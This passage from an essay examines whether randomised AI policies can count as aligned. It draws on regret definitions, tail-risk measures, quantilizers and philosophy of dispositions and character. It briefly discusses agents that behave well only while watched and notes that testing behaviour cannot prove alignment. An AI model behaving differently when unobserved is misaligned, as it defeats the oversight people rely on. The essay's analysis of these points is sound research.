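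An action's effects can come much later, so one adds up the rewards over time, usually giving later ones less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on each of three steps is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. When several futures are possible, the expected value is the average of their totals, weighted by probability. If the robot has a 0.8 probability of turning left, which gives a total of 30, and a 0.2 probability of turning right, which gives a total of 20, its expected value is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28.

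Let V(π, s) be the expected value of following the policy π from state s, and let V\*(s) be the highest expected value that any policy could achieve from there. The difference between them is the policy's regret in that state. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a policy ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest regret we will tolerate, and a policy is exactly aligned if it meets the condition with ε = 0. Both values are calculated from the human's reward function, whatever the robot's own objective is.

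This definition judges a policy by its average performance over chance outcomes in each state. The policy has to do well enough in every state, including states it may never reach, so a program that behaves well only while someone is watching fails if the model includes states where nobody is watching.

As a result, a random policy can count as aligned even when a deterministic version of it doesn't. In the earlier example with four prompts and four seeds, let each prompt be a state and a bad answer be worth 1 less than a good one. If the operator draws a new seed for each request, the regret is 0.25 on every prompt. If she fixes seed 1, the regret is 1 on prompts A and D and 0 on the others. With ε = 0.3, only the random version is aligned.

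### Choosing among equally good actions

The café program that picks tea or coffee at random has zero regret if the two drinks are equally good, because the average of two equal values is that same value, whatever the probabilities. But if the program gives any probability to a worse drink, the average falls below the best value and the regret is positive. A policy is therefore exactly aligned when, in every state, it gives positive probability only to the best actions. Brown and colleagues accordingly include stochastic policies among the optimal ones. This condition matches the strict reading of "always" in the argument from guarantee, except that it requires the best actions rather than acceptable ones.

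An agent could also meet the definition by luck. If its reward function gave every state zero, it would be indifferent between all policies and might happen to follow a perfect one. When Brown and colleagues judge an agent by its reward function, they require every policy that is best by the agent's rewards to also be best by the human's. The indifferent agent fails this stricter condition because harmful policies are also best by its rewards. Anyone persuaded by the argument from authorship will prefer the stricter condition, since it concerns what the agent is pursuing as well as what it does.

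### Why observed actions can't prove exact alignment

Suppose a tester can put the agent in any state and see what it does, but can't look inside it. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such tests can establish exact alignment, even if there are only finitely many states and actions. Their proof uses an agent that picks each action with equal probability. If two of four actions are best, the probability that it picks a best one twenty times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. The probability stays above zero for any finite number of tests, so an agent that isn't aligned can always pass.

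The difficulty disappears if the tester can read the agent's probabilities, because she can then check that every action with a positive probability in a given state is among the best available there. It also disappears if she knows that the agent is deterministic, because she then needs to observe only one action in each state. Determinism therefore makes exact alignment easier to verify, which may be part of why people associate the two.

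The operator of a language model can read the probabilities of its tokens, but there are too many possible texts to check. Repeated sampling can still give evidence that failures are rare.

Brown and colleagues also look for a better way to test a robot than watching it, similar to a driving test. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it only picks actions that are best by its own reward function, and that its rewards depend on the same features of the world as the human's. A few questions about the robot's preferences can then be enough. In one simulated world, a robot crosses an island where the goal has a reward of 50, each ordinary square −1 and each water square −50. A tester can determine whether the robot is exactly aligned with two questions, asking whether it would rather reach the goal than wander over more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary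 squares than water.

In a driving simulation, the researchers allowed some regret, and the tester knew the human's values only through her choices. The best tests classified every robot correctly when a program played the human. In a pilot study, a test based on real people's choices was right 72% of the time.

The assumption of rationality excludes the agents that are hardest to judge, because a rational agent in this sense acts at random only between actions it ranks equally. A robot that prefers dry land but slips into the water one time in a thousand would still answer both questions about the island correctly. The test would show that the robot's preferences are right, which is close to intent alignment, but would not detect that its policy has positive regret.

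### Four actions with known values

Regret is easiest to examine in a single state. The hospital robot has picked up the medicine and has four options. It can take the left or right corridor, each worth 10. It can wait for the lift, which makes the medicine late and is worth 4. Or it can push through a crowded ward and injure someone, which is worth −590. These values include everything that follows from each action.

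| Policy | Expected value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left corridor half the time, right corridor half the time | 10 | 0 |
| Always the lift | 4 | 6 |
| A corridor 99% of the time, the lift 1% | 9.94 | 0.06 |
| A corridor 99.99% of the time, the crowded ward 0.01% | 9.94 | 0.06 |

The robot that always takes the lift is perfectly predictable and has by far the highest regret. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robots that use a corridor at least 99% of the time count as aligned.

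Two of these robots have the same regret. The first, which I will call the late robot, is late about a hundred times in 10,000 deliveries. The second, the dangerous robot, is never late but has a 63% chance of injuring at least one person over the same number of deliveries. Most hospitals would surely prefer the late robot.

A defender of expected value can answer that −590 already includes everything bad about injuring someone. With that figure, the loss from an injury is a hundred times the loss from a late delivery, and the dangerous robot makes its mistake a hundredth as often. If we still prefer the late robot, we should admit that an injury is worse than −590 and change the number. I think this answer is right in many cases, because people often set penalties without much thought.

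Even if the numbers are right, a tester has reason to treat the two robots differently, because nobody knows such small probabilities exactly. If she has underestimated both robots' error rates by 0.09 percentage points, the late robot's regret is 0.0654 instead of 0.06, while the dangerous robot's is 0.6, ten times what she thought. A hospital may also be unable to treat a hundred punctual deliveries as making up for an injury.

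### Limits on support, probability of violation and tail risk

The simplest way to separate the two robots is to limit the support, which is the set of actions with nonzero probability. If the hospital requires that the crowded ward has probability zero, the late robot passes and the dangerous one fails. This is practical for a robot with few possible actions, but it treats a robot that injures someone in one delivery out of 10,000 the same as one that injures someone in half of its deliveries.

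Another option is to limit the probability of breaking a rule. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes this and treats alignment as a property of the whole distribution of outcomes that a policy produces. An evaluator simulates the policy many times, in many possible versions of the world, and measures the share of runs that violate a stated constraint. If the constraint is that no one is injured, this share should be about 0 for the late robot and 0.0001 for the dangerous one. But the result depends on the constraint. If the hospital also counts late medicine as a violation, the late robot's violation probability is 0.01, a hundred times the dangerous robot's.

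Duffey therefore adds conditional value at risk, a measure taken from work on financial and engineering risk. It is the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 1% of cases. If loss is the shortfall from the best action, a late delivery has a loss of 6 and an injury a loss of 600.

| Average loss in | Late robot | Dangerous robot |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (regret) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
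| The worst 1% | 6 | 6 |
| The worst 0.1% | 6 | 60 |
| The worst 0.01% | 6 | 600 |

The hospital would have learned nothing new by choosing 1%. The dangerous robot's worst 1% of deliveries contains one injury for every 99 perfectly good ones, and the average is again 6. The measure distinguishes the robots only if the evaluator chooses a smaller percentage, and to choose it she has to know roughly how rare the disaster is.

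Ties also cause a problem. Duffey's formula for simulated runs averages every run whose loss reaches the cutoff for the worst cases. If the evaluator simulates the dangerous robot 10,000 times and sees one injury, the cutoff for the worst 0.1% is a loss of zero. All 10,000 runs reach that cutoff, so the formula gives 0.06 instead of 60. To get 60, she has to average only 10 runs, the one with the injury and nine of the tied runs.

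Under Duffey's proposal, a policy is admissible if its violation probability and its conditional value at risk are both below thresholds that an institution has set. Admissible policies are then compared by expected value. Duffey accepts that choosing the thresholds is a value judgement. The results also depend on which worlds are simulated, so the dangerous robot will look perfect if no simulation includes a crowded ward.

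An evaluator could instead judge a policy by a quantile, the level that a given share of outcomes falls below. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) propose an algorithm for finding the best policy by this criterion in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, because expected reward isn't always suitable. But a quantile can completely fail to reflect a rare disaster. The 0.5% quantile of delivery outcomes is 4 for the late robot and 10 for the dangerous one, so this criterion favours the robot that injures people.

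### Scoring rules by how far they promote a value

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a norm, meaning a rule that governs behaviour, promotes a value such as equality. It describes the world as states connected by transitions. Each transition has a number between −1 and 1 for how much a particular person, judging by a particular value, prefers the new state to the old one. A norm changes which transitions are possible or where they lead. Its degree of alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over every transition in every possible path through the resulting world.

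Sierra and colleagues use the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other player gets nothing. Sierra and colleagues compare no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that leaves a gain of 3 untaxed and takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. One of their measures of inequality is the difference between the players' total gains, divided by the larger total.

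Suppose the players cooperate in the first round and one defects in the second. Without taxes, their totals go from 6 and 6 to 6 and 15, so inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, or 0.6, and the transition scores −0.6. With the flat tax, the totals go from 4 and 4 to 4 and 10, which also scores −0.6. With the incremental tax, they go from 3 and 3 to 3 and 7, which scores −0.57.

The simulations, which sampled 20,000 ten-round games, gave the same ranking by this measure whenever one player could make only one move and the other chose at random between two. When both players chose at random, no tax did better than another.

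The players in these simulations behave randomly, so the approach can handle chance. But the definition gives every transition the same weight, however likely it is. If we applied it to the hospital robot, a trip through the crowded ward would count as much as a trip down a corridor, and the score would be the same whether the robot injured someone once in a lifetime or every day. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real transitions aren't equally likely, and suggest giving less weight to improbable ones where the probabilities are known. The score would then be an expected value, which, like regret, could hide a rare disaster among many good outcomes. They also mention that the variance of the preferences might matter, but leave this for later work.

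*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) builds on this measure with the example of a self-driving car. The rule "always drive slow" scores 0 for safety because the calculation counts only the case where the car starts safe and stays safe. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. In the paper's model, a slow car stays safe with a probability of 0.9 at each step, so the score for "always drive slow" leaves out a 0.1 probability that the car becomes unsafe.

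### Quantilizers, which randomise for the sake of safety

The best random policy never has lower regret than the best deterministic one. A limit on the probability of violation can change this, since an agent may then do best by taking a fast but risky route only as often as the limit allows. Jessica Taylor, an American researcher then at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent that acts at random because this makes it safer. Taylor called it a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

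A utility function, the numerical goal we give an agent, may leave out things we care about. MIRI's example is an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with a utility function that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. If causing a crash scores highest, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will cause one.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probabilities that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

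Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most the expected cost of the base distribution divided by q. The cost here is any harm that the utility function leaves out, and it can't be negative. A quantilizer discards everything outside the top share q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q so that they add up to 1 again. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. The bound holds even if we don't know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are.

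Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which make profits of £1, £2 and so on up to £1,000. The most profitable plan also costs other investors £10,000, a loss the utility function does not include. The other plans do no harm.

| Agent | Average profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | £500.50 | £10 | £490.50 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | £950.50 | £100 | £850.50 |
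| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | £995.50 | £1,000 | −£4.50 |
| Maximiser | £1,000 | £10,000 | −£9,000 |

A quantilizer's expected harm is exactly ten times the imitator's at q = 0.1 and a hundred times at q = 0.01, so the bound can't be any tighter. If we judge by profit alone, which is the stated goal, the maximiser looks perfectly aligned because it has zero regret, while the first quantilizer has a regret of £49.50. If we judge by profit minus harm, which is what we care about, the best plan is the one that makes £999. The maximiser is then the least aligned agent, with a regret of £9,999 compared with the first quantilizer's £148.50.

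A deterministic agent can't offer the same protection. It gives one action probability 1, and if a person would have taken that action one time in a thousand, the expected harm can be a thousand times the person's. *When to use quantilization* extends this point to agents that maximise a mixture of utility and resemblance to human behaviour, because they too tend to settle on a single action. Taylor showed that, for any limit on how much more likely an agent may be than a person to take an action, no strategy within that limit achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. The quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows, so shifting probability to other actions can't raise its expected utility.

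The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that we would want to draw many actions from this distribution without ever drawing a bad one, and that nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. The paper suggests training a model on what people do. But if people sometimes do terrible things, the quantilizer may do them up to 1/q times as often.

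Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI acknowledges. If an agent quantilises two decisions separately with q = 1/8, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as before. This does little damage if the harms add up, since the expected total stays within eight times the original. But it is dangerous if the harm comes from combining the actions, as with two chemicals that are safe until mixed. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes a kind of independence between costs that rules out such cases.

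Quantilization also works badly when ordinary actions often have very large effects, good or bad. A person's large harms may be outweighed by large unplanned benefits, and a quantilizer might multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. *When to use quantilization* notes that Taylor's result assumes the effects left out of the utility function can only make things worse. If those effects could be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. A maximiser also has a guarantee when the omitted harm can't exceed some fixed amount, and it may then do better than a quantilizer.

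### Can a reward function capture a person's values?

All of this assumes that numbers can represent what matters. Roff (2020) observes in *Expected Utilitarianism* that even wanting AI to be beneficial subtly commits us to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Many people think instead that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, but a reward function seems to allow enough good to outweigh the wrong.

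Exact alignment can require an agent to risk injuring someone for a surprisingly small gain. Suppose the hospital robot finds a shortcut that delivers the medicine slightly sooner, which raises the value from 10 to 10.1, but has a 0.0001 probability of injuring someone. The expected value is 0.9999 × 10.1 − 0.0001 × 590, or about 10.04. Exact alignment then requires the robot to take the shortcut every time, and a robot that refused to endanger anyone to save a few seconds would have positive regret. With a harsher penalty the robot would stay in the corridor, but for any finite penalty, a small enough probability of injury would make the shortcut required again.

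Some people will accept this result. We let ambulances and delivery vans drive past schools, although we know that this will eventually injure someone. Others can keep the reward function and add a limit on what the robot may do, and they don't have to give the limit a value to be weighed against rewards. Duffey, for example, compares expected values only among admissible policies.

Fairness raises a different difficulty, especially for agents that act at random. If it is equally good for Adams or Zhang to get the medicine in Broome's case of the two patients and the single dose, a hospital that always gives it to Adams has zero regret, and so does a hospital that draws lots. When rewards depend only on who gets the dose, the lottery's expected reward is an average of the rewards for its two possible results, so it can't exceed both. The definition therefore permits the lottery but doesn't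 account for the view that fairness requires it.

One reply is to describe the results more fully. "Zhang gets the dose after a fair draw" is a different state from "Zhang gets the dose because the clerk likes her", and we can give the first a higher reward. This works, but "hold a lottery" then becomes an action with its own value, which a deterministic agent could also choose. It also makes the framework very permissive. Brown and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so it means almost nothing that some reward function fits an agent's behaviour. The function must also be the right one, which the mathematics can't determine.

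A more radical reply is to define alignment without rewards. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong can list the permissible acts in each situation and call an agent aligned to the degree that it keeps to them. This definition also covers stochastic policies, since we can ask whether every act the policy might produce is permissible, or how probable an impermissible act is. So a random agent can be called aligned even if the objection to reward functions is right. But a list of permissible acts doesn't distinguish a white lie from a fraud, so comparing imperfect agents requires some way to rank failures, which may turn out to be something like a reward function.

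Either way, someone has to write the values down. Barez and Torr list this as a limitation of their approach, because values are abstract, subjective and nuanced. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) reports that there was still no foundational computational model of human values, and proposes one based on research in social psychology. Even a good model would work only if people's preferences were consistent enough for it to describe.

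## How people with variable behaviour are called honest, loyal or aligned

People call one another honest, loyal or aligned without writing down a reward function, even though they know that everyone's behaviour varies. How they use these words is therefore evidence about how much consistency alignment requires, as are psychologists' measurements of that behaviour.

### Aligned with an employer's values

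Managers talk of staff who are "aligned with our values", and organisational psychologists study a similar idea called "value congruence". In *The Value of Value Congruence*, Edwards and Cable (2009) define it as the similarity between an individual's values and an organisation's, where values are general beliefs about how important it is to behave in certain ways or achieve certain ends. *Leader-Follower Values Congruence* (2009), which compares the values leaders say they transmit with the values followers say they use at work, also uses the term "values alignment process".

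Researchers usually measure congruence by asking people about it. *Does congruence between a descendant entrepreneur's personality traits and family business values matter for succession?* used three statements, such as "My personal values match my organization's values and culture", which people rated from 1 to 5. Edwards and Cable asked employees to rate how important each of eight work values, including altruism, pay, security and autonomy, was to them and at their organisation. Someone who gives autonomy a 5 for herself and a 2 for her employer matches her employer poorly on autonomy. This is subjective fit, because she supplies both ratings. To measure objective fit, researchers get the ratings of the employer from other people, such as managers or colleagues.

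Neither method involves observing behaviour. An accountant who values integrity and works for a firm that does too can falsify his expenses once and still truthfully give the same ratings as before. Value congruence is therefore close to the sense of "aligned" that concerns aims, and it does not measure how often a person acts on them.

Edwards and Cable tested four explanations for why employees whose values match their organisation's tend to be happier at work. Shared values might help people communicate, make the organisation easier to predict, make colleagues like one another, or lead employees to trust their employer. The data came from a survey of four water treatment agencies, which 997 of 3,649 invited employees completed. Trust had the strongest association with job satisfaction: with the other factors held constant, one standard deviation more trust went with 0.51 standard deviations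 more satisfaction, averaged over the eight values. The figures were 0.19 for liking one's colleagues, 0.11 for communication and −0.03 for predictability, the last of which was not distinguishable from zero.

Edwards and Cable define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because you expect they won't harm you. Predictability contributed a little to trust, with a coefficient of 0.12, but these employees seem to have cared much more about whether their employer meant them well than about whether they could predict its actions. A survey with a 27% response rate can't show that trust causes satisfaction, and this one measured the predictability of an organisation, not of a colleague. Still, the result doesn't suggest that people who look for shared values are really looking for predictability.

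How highly both parties rate a value also matters. For five of the eight values, trust tended to be higher when employee and organisation both rated the value highly than when both rated it low. Two parties who are equally indifferent to altruism have matching values, but they have less reason to trust each other than two who both care about it. *Does it take more than ideals?*, a study of 672 employees, argues that researchers should also compare what employees and organisations try to avoid. This seems right for alignment, since we often most want to know what a person won't do.

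### Aligned with a client, a neighbour or evolution

Someone can also be called aligned with the interests of a principal, the person they act for. An estate agent who earns a percentage of the sale price does better when the seller does, whatever the agent's values are. Arrangements like this reduce how much the principal has to rely on the agent's character. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it safe enough to delegate tasks to people, but still do not constrain AI systems.

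In 2022 the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are a neglected source of evidence about alignment. Some people come to care deeply about others, including children and animals that have no power over them. Some learning process must produce this care, and engineers might be able to work out how it operates and adapt it. A comment on the online essay *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* treats even the variation between people as encouraging. If one person in a thousand is as kind as we would want an AI to be, then halving the population about ten times, keeping the kinder half each time, would be enough to reach that level, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

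Critics reply that most people are kind mainly to those about as powerful as themselves, and that the small number of vegans shows how people treat the weak. One commenter on the essay traces human kindness to kinship and the exchange of favours, and expects neither to restrain a machine that could easily overpower us. Supporters of Turner and Pope answer that kinship and exchange explain why evolution favoured kindness, but not how a brain learns it. They point out that the Wright brothers could study birds without having to evolve them again. It remains unclear whether what makes people kind would also work in a much more powerful machine. But both sides assume that some people are aligned with others, although nobody treats others well on every occasion.

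A more disputed usage makes evolution the standard. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet their descendants use contraception, so some AI researchers cite humanity as a case of misalignment. *The curious case* replies that many people want children, not just sex, and go through expensive fertility treatment to have them. A commenter objects that almost no men have hundreds of children by donating sperm, though a man could do so at little cost beyond travel.

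In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online dialogue, Jacob Cannell defends the view that humans are an alignment success. He judges the species as a whole and estimates that its genes are more than 10,000 times as numerous as those of a typical great ape species. Because evolution works by trial and error across many variants, he expects many individuals to fail, and he thinks a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is not. His opponent looks at what individuals try to do, which is rarely to spread their genes. By the end, the opponent has also stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, but because evolution doesn't plan and he doubts that it has a goal for anyone to be aligned with. Pope came to reject a related use of the comparison, arguing in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human history is no precedent for an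 AI whose abilities suddenly outgrow its good behaviour.

The dialogue shows that our judgement of an agent depends on whose conduct we average. A bank whose cashiers hand over the right money 99.9% of the time may be reliable even if one dishonest cashier makes all the errors. Words such as "honest" and "loyal" normally describe the individual cashier rather than the bank.

### Breaking glasses and losing tempers

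We can call a glass fragile although it has never broken. Philosophers have used such examples to work out what it takes to have a disposition, and many of their results carry over to character. According to the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out,

an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

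A fragile glass would break if someone struck it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives the example of an irascible man, who would become angry if someone provoked him. Similarly, an honest woman would tell the truth if someone asked her a question.

Lewis argues that the analysis is false, and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. A disposition can be "finkish", meaning that it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and resolves to cast a spell if anyone strikes it, making it sturdy before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, but it must still be fragile, because it is exactly like every other glass from the same production line, and those glasses are fragile.

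Other counterexamples involve things that block a disposition or imitate one. A carefully packed glass is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility, so the glass wouldn't break if someone struck it. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if someone struck it within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any piece he hears. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing the cases differently. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing.

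Few people would say that a clerk was honest before she was offered a bribe if the offer was enough to make her lie, though Lewis's reasoning about the sorcerer's glass implies that she was. The difference is probably that the sorcerer would remove the glass's fragility, whereas the clerk would give up her honesty herself. Her readiness to do so is part of her character. If she would lie only after a gangster threatened her children, we might well say that she had been honest until he broke her.

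Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raise a problem that matters more for variable behaviour. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel: it would break if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. The block still isn't fragile, and a crystal glass that would survive one particular kind of fall still is. Fragility also comes in degrees, while a conditional is simply true or false.

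Their solution is to use many conditionals. An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in "some suitable proportion" of the specific cases of C. The glass has the disposition because it would break in many kinds of fall, and the block lacks it because it would break in only one. The suitable proportion depends on the disposition. A man who loses his temper at one provocation in five is irascible, but a witness who answers only four questions in five truthfully is not honest.

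### When the response is only probable

Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, tests this proposal on an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. Such an object is surely fragile. But on the standard theory of conditionals, "it would break if dropped like this" is true only if it breaks in all the most similar possible worlds where someone drops it like this, and in some of those worlds it survives. The conditional is therefore false for every kind of fall, so the proposal implies that the object has no disposition to break.

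The same difficulty arises for people. Suppose Ruth and Omar each face a hundred equally common kinds of situation in which they could lie. Ruth has a 1% chance of lying in each. Omar always lies in one kind and never lies in the others.

| What we count | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the person would tell the truth | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Situations where the person would probably tell the truth | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
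| Share of all possible outcomes where the person tells the truth | 99% | 99% |

If we count the first way, Ruth has no disposition to tell the truth, which is absurd. Like the mistake in the argument from guarantee, this one comes from asking what an agent would do in every possible outcome.

Manley and Wasserman suggest the second way of counting for worlds where chance plays a part. Vetter prefers the third, which treats each complete possible course of events as one case. Her method needs only a threshold for how many cases are enough, whereas theirs also needs one for how probable truth-telling must be in each situation. She also finds it odd to describe a disposition to break as a disposition to have a high chance of breaking. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. On either account, an agent that acts probabilistically can be disposed to tell the truth.

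Vetter's count doesn't show a difference between Ruth and Omar that would matter to an employer. If the one situation in which Omar fails is cashing up at the end of the day, he shouldn't have the job, even though his overall score is as good as Ruth's. His weakness is like the concrete block's weak corner, because anyone who discovers it can exploit it every time.

### Aristotle's firm state and Pettit's possible circumstances

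Aristotle requires more than a good proportion of truthful answers. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares virtue with knowing grammar. Someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone else's prompting without being a grammarian. To act virtuously, a person must know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state. The man who tossed a coin over the wallet knew what he was doing but failed the other two conditions.

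Aristotle requires the state of character to be unchanging, but he expects the acts to vary, since the generous amount to give depends on what the giver can afford. He also says that we don't blame a person who strays a little from the right course, only one who strays further, and that reasoning can't easily determine how far is too far. His condition rules out someone who is honest one month and dishonest the next, but not someone whose settled honesty occasionally falls slightly short. A stochastic policy can be firm in this sense. Ruth's 1% might stay the same all her life, although Aristotle would presumably want it to be zero for anything serious.

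In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some goods require people to treat us well even in circumstances that may never arise, which gives us a reason to care about their settled states as well as their acts. A salesman may do you as many favours as a friend does, but the friend would still help if it became inconvenient or she had nothing to gain. Honesty similarly requires people to tell the truth across a range of possible circumstances, including some in which a lie would benefit them. The range has limits, and a friend doesn't have to stand by you whatever you do to her.

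For Pettit, the probability of these circumstances is not all that matters. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master will almost certainly leave him alone, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. If a friend would desert you only if you caught a disease that one person in 10,000 gets, the expected harm from her disloyalty is very small, but you might still feel that you had never had a friend.

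Pettit's account doesn't require the friend to be deterministic. Suppose she would help you 99 times out of 100 whether you were rich or poor, ill or well. Her help is robust, or nearly so. Now suppose she would always help if you were rich and never if you were poor, and that you have a 99% chance of staying rich. She is just as likely to help overall, but her help depends on your money in a way that friendship shouldn't. Pettit's account therefore gives us a reason to prefer Ruth to Omar that a simple count of outcomes doesn't.

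### One lie, no temptation, and a camera in the shop

An honest woman might lie once, telling her employer that her train was late when she had overslept. The simple conditional analysis would imply either that she wasn't honest that morning or that "would tell the truth if asked" left out some condition. Manley and Wasserman can say that she is honest because she would tell the truth in most such cases. For Pettit, it would matter whether any small embarrassment would have made her lie. The lie may be a rare lapse or a sign that she lies whenever the truth is awkward, and we can't tell which until we know what she would have done on other mornings.

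A perfect record of honesty tells us little about someone who has never had a reason to lie. A man who has spent his life in a remote monastery, with no money to handle and no secrets to keep, may be thoroughly honest, just as a glass that nobody has struck may be fragile. He may also be someone who would swindle others if he had the chance. Aristotle offers some reassurance, since he holds that a person who loves truth and tells it when nothing is at stake will be even more truthful when something is. This is partly an empirical claim, and if people respond differently to small and large temptations, it is doubtful.

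Suppose a shop assistant never steals because there is a camera over the till. The camera masks his disposition to steal without removing it, as packing masks a glass's fragility. Choi and Gundersen's way of talking is also useful here. It is true that he isn't disposed to steal in this shop as it is now, which is useful for the insurer to know. But he is still disposed to steal when nobody is watching, and the owner needs to know this before she takes the camera down.

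On Manley and Wasserman's proposal, whether the shop assistant is loyal depends on whether unwatched shifts are among the relevant cases. Anyone who wants loyalty, and not just no money missing from the till, has to include those shifts, however rare they are. The assistant isn't aligned with the owner's interests, although the shop's arrangements are.

### Eleven thousand schoolchildren

The American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the classic tests of whether honesty in one situation carries over to others. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren, mostly aged 8 to 16, opportunities to cheat, lie and steal when it seemed that nobody would find out. In one test, the children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already recorded their original answers. In another, they marked small circles with their eyes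 shut, which is so difficult that a high score showed they had peeped. In other tests, they reported their own results in athletic contests, or played with a puzzle box containing a coin they could steal.

In Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty, the average correlation between behaviour on different kinds of test was about 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half the children had cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that 61.5% of those who cheated on one also cheated on the other, compared with 38.5% of those who hadn't. Cheating on one test therefore only weakly predicted cheating on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that children had habits tied to specific situations rather than a unified trait of honesty.

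The children were much more consistent when a situation was repeated. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at about 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test six months later. Many of them were therefore more like Omar than Ruth, because their behaviour varied more between situations than between repetitions of the same one.

Later psychologists found more unity in the data. Roger Burton reanalysed the results in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), and found that a single common factor accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation between children. Averaging also makes a large difference. If any two tests have a correlation of r, then the correlation between the total over k tests and the total over k other tests of the same sort is

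kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23, this is 0.73 for nine tests and 0.90 for thirty. A teacher who watched her pupils on thirty occasions could therefore rank their honesty over the next thirty quite accurately, although any single occasion is a poor guide.

She would be much less accurate at predicting a child's behaviour on one more occasion. The total over nine tests has a correlation of only 0.41 with behaviour on a tenth, and even with unlimited tests the correlation could not exceed 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Someone deciding whether to leave a particular child alone with the charity box would still be taking a risk.

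### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson, an American psychologist, made variation in behaviour part of the definition of a trait. *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) reports three studies in which people described their recent behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks, for example how talkative or hard-working they had been in the last hour. Fleeson calls each answer a state, and he treats a person's trait as the whole distribution of these states.

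He found that the typical person regularly behaved at nearly every level of every trait he measured, so quiet people were sometimes talkative and careful people were sometimes careless. Yet each person's average level was almost perfectly stable, so a person who was more talkative than others in one part of the study was also more talkative in the rest. The amount each person varied was also stable. Some of the variation came from people responding to circumstances, since those whose extraversion varied most were those who reacted most to situations that invite it.

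Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) later analysed fifteen such studies, with about 500 people and over 20,000 reports, to compare how people behaved with how they had described their personalities in questionnaires. The questionnaires correlated with average behaviour at 0.42 to 0.56, so people's general descriptions of themselves were fairly informative about their averages, though the same people supplied both kinds of data.

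A distribution is a good way to describe a stochastic agent's trait, because the agent can have a definite trait without doing the same thing each time. But the average alone doesn't show how often the agent fails seriously. Suppose we could score a person's honesty each hour on a scale from 1 to 7, where anything below 3 is a serious deception, and the scores were normally distributed. One clerk has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is more honest on average, but she seriously deceives someone in about 2.3% of hours, compared with 0.13% for the second.

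Fleeson's early studies also measured broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and honesty might behave differently. *Who Lies?* (Daniel Heck and colleagues, 2018) combined sixteen studies in which about 5,000 participants had a chance to cheat for money. People who scored lower on a questionnaire for honesty and humility were more likely to cheat.

### Harman and Doris against character

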